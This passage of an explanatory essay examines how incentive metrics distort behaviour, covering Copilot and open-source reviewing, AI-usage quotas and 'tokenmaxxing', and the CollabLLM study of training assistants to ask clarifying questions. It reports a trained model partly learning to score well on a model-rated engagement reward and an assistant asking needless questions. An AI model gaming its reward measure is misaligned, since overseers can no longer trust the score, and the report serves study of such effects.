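A manager who scored people by commits would conclude that the newcomers had improved greatly and the veterans had slipped. The score would leave out the veterans' extra reviewing, which allowed the newcomers' code into the project. If pay depended on that score, veterans would earn more by writing their own code instead of reviewing. Xu and colleagues did not test such a pay scheme, so their study does not show how people would respond to one.

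The evidence that the newcomers' gains reduced veterans' own output is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 6.5% rise in veterans' reviews could be due to chance (p = 0.086), although there is stronger evidence that they reviewed code in about 5% more projects. By the paper's estimate, a veteran did about 10 more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. So few extra reviews can hardly explain so large a drop. Veterans also didn't submit measurably fewer pull requests, so some may have put the same work into fewer commits.

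Sorting people by past activity creates another problem, because someone who ranks near the top after an unusually busy year will probably be less busy the next year, and someone near the bottom will probably be busier, with or without Copilot. It isn't clear how much of this effect the comparison with other languages removes. The effect could explain part of the changes in commits, but it wouldn't explain why the busiest contributors did more reviewing.

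Xu and colleagues also couldn't see who used Copilot, and the 2021 preview was far less capable than current coding agents. Reviewing may be a larger burden now that people can generate entire contributions with little effort. They mention the open-source project cURL, which used to pay outsiders for each genuine security flaw they reported. It ended this bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. The sender of a false report loses almost nothing, but a maintainer still has to read it, so the bounty rewarded individuals for their own findings and left maintainers to do the checking.

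### Quotas for using AI

Some employers have begun to score how much each employee uses AI. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal assistant. Many more employees tried the assistant, but their monthly counts clustered at 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

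The company later changed the incentive and lowered the target to 100. Because branches made the change at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task ones accounted for about 90% of the fall. The number of useful queries hardly changed, and monthly sales per sales employee rose by 7%.

Amazon had similar trouble with an internal leaderboard of AI use. Tilo (2026), in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*, reports that the company shut it down over "tokenmaxxing", or using AI more just to raise the count. Amazon then revised its role guideline for software engineers.

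A usage score is an even poorer signal than individual output, because a query counts whether or not it produces anything. But gaming a score is different from refusing to help a colleague, and the study of the medical-device company measured only the gaming. A record of how often employees answered each other's questions before and after the quota would be needed to show whether they also helped each other less.

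### Why an assistant guesses instead of asking

An AI assistant can often help a person most by asking a question. For example, a user who asks for "a short report on the sales figures" may not have said who will read it. But developers commonly train language models by rewarding each reply on its own, so asking who the readers are may earn less reward than writing the report immediately.

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings and the assistant can do the job perfectly once it knows which one the user intends. If only the next reply counts, a guess scores 0.5 on average and a question scores 0, so the assistant learns to guess. If the final result counts, asking scores 1, minus a little for the user's time. When the user catches and corrects half of the wrong guesses, guessing scores 0.75, minus a deduction for the time the corrections take. Rewarding a single reply therefore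 works like an own-output reward.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead gave each reply credit for the conversation that follows it. Their program takes the conversation so far, adds a candidate reply and plays out several continuations. A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see. The program scores each continuation and averages the scores:

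credit for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement).

Task success is measured by comparing the final document, code or answer with a reference. The length penalty grows with the number of tokens the user must read and write, and is capped at 1. Another model rates engagement from 0 to 1. To save computation, the program looks only a few turns ahead.

In the version that performed best on most measures, the program scores alternative replies to the same conversation and trains the assistant to prefer the one with more credit. This is much like how C3 credits a replaced message, except that here one of the teammates is a simulated person.

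In an example from Wu and colleagues, a simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model wrote one immediately and, without being asked, also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words. The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. The trained model first asked which splitting tool the user wanted and how to handle errors, and its program passed every test.

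Three reward rules scored those opening replies differently. A model that rated helpfulness scored the immediate answer higher because it looked more complete. A test of whether the reply solved the task gave both zero, since one was wrong and the other contained no program. A rule that gave each reply credit for the next two or three turns strongly favoured the reply that asked questions.

### More questions, including unnecessary ones

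Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users on document editing, coding and maths problems. They compared it with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask follow-up questions.

| Result | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Trained with CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, similarity to target (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
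| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Tokens per maths conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |

Averaged over the three tasks, the trained model's best scores were 18.5% higher than those of the model given only instructions. The gains look smaller in percentage points, and the trained model still failed most of the coding and maths tasks. Wu and colleagues also report that conversations were 46% more interactive, but a model judged this. The training reward included a model's rating of engagement, so the trained model was partly learning to do well on that kind of measure.

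Wu and colleagues tested the credit rule more directly on the document task by training three versions of the model, each with a different reward for the immediate reply. One reward combined task success, length and engagement, as CollabLLM's does, but excluded future turns. All three versions did worse than those that learned from simulated continuations. Simulating more turns generally helped, and two turns gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation.

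To test whether the model had learned when to ask, the researchers had the version trained on coding answer questions about a passage. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, did so on only 15.4%.

The trained model also asked for clarification more often when it didn't need to. It answered 72.3% of the clear questions directly, down from 90.4%. If asking unnecessarily is as bad as failing to ask when a question is ambiguous, training improved the model's choices only where more than about a third of questions are ambiguous. In ordinary use, the share could easily be lower.

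Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns, without knowing which one it was. People using the trained model spent 10.4% less time than those using the untrained one, and 15.6% less than those using the assistant instructed to ask questions. Users of that last assistant complained that it kept asking the same things.

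Of the people who used the trained model, 56.9% rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39.3% of those who used the untrained model. This 17.6-point difference matches the 17.6% gain in satisfaction that the paper highlights. The percentages imply groups of about 60 people, so the margin of error is about 18 points and the true difference may be much smaller.

In their comments, people praised the trained model for making them think of things they hadn't considered, while one user of the untrained model wrote that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". But the trained model also asked some people for information they had already given. The reward measures user effort mainly by the number of tokens, so a short question that annoys the user lowers the reward very little.
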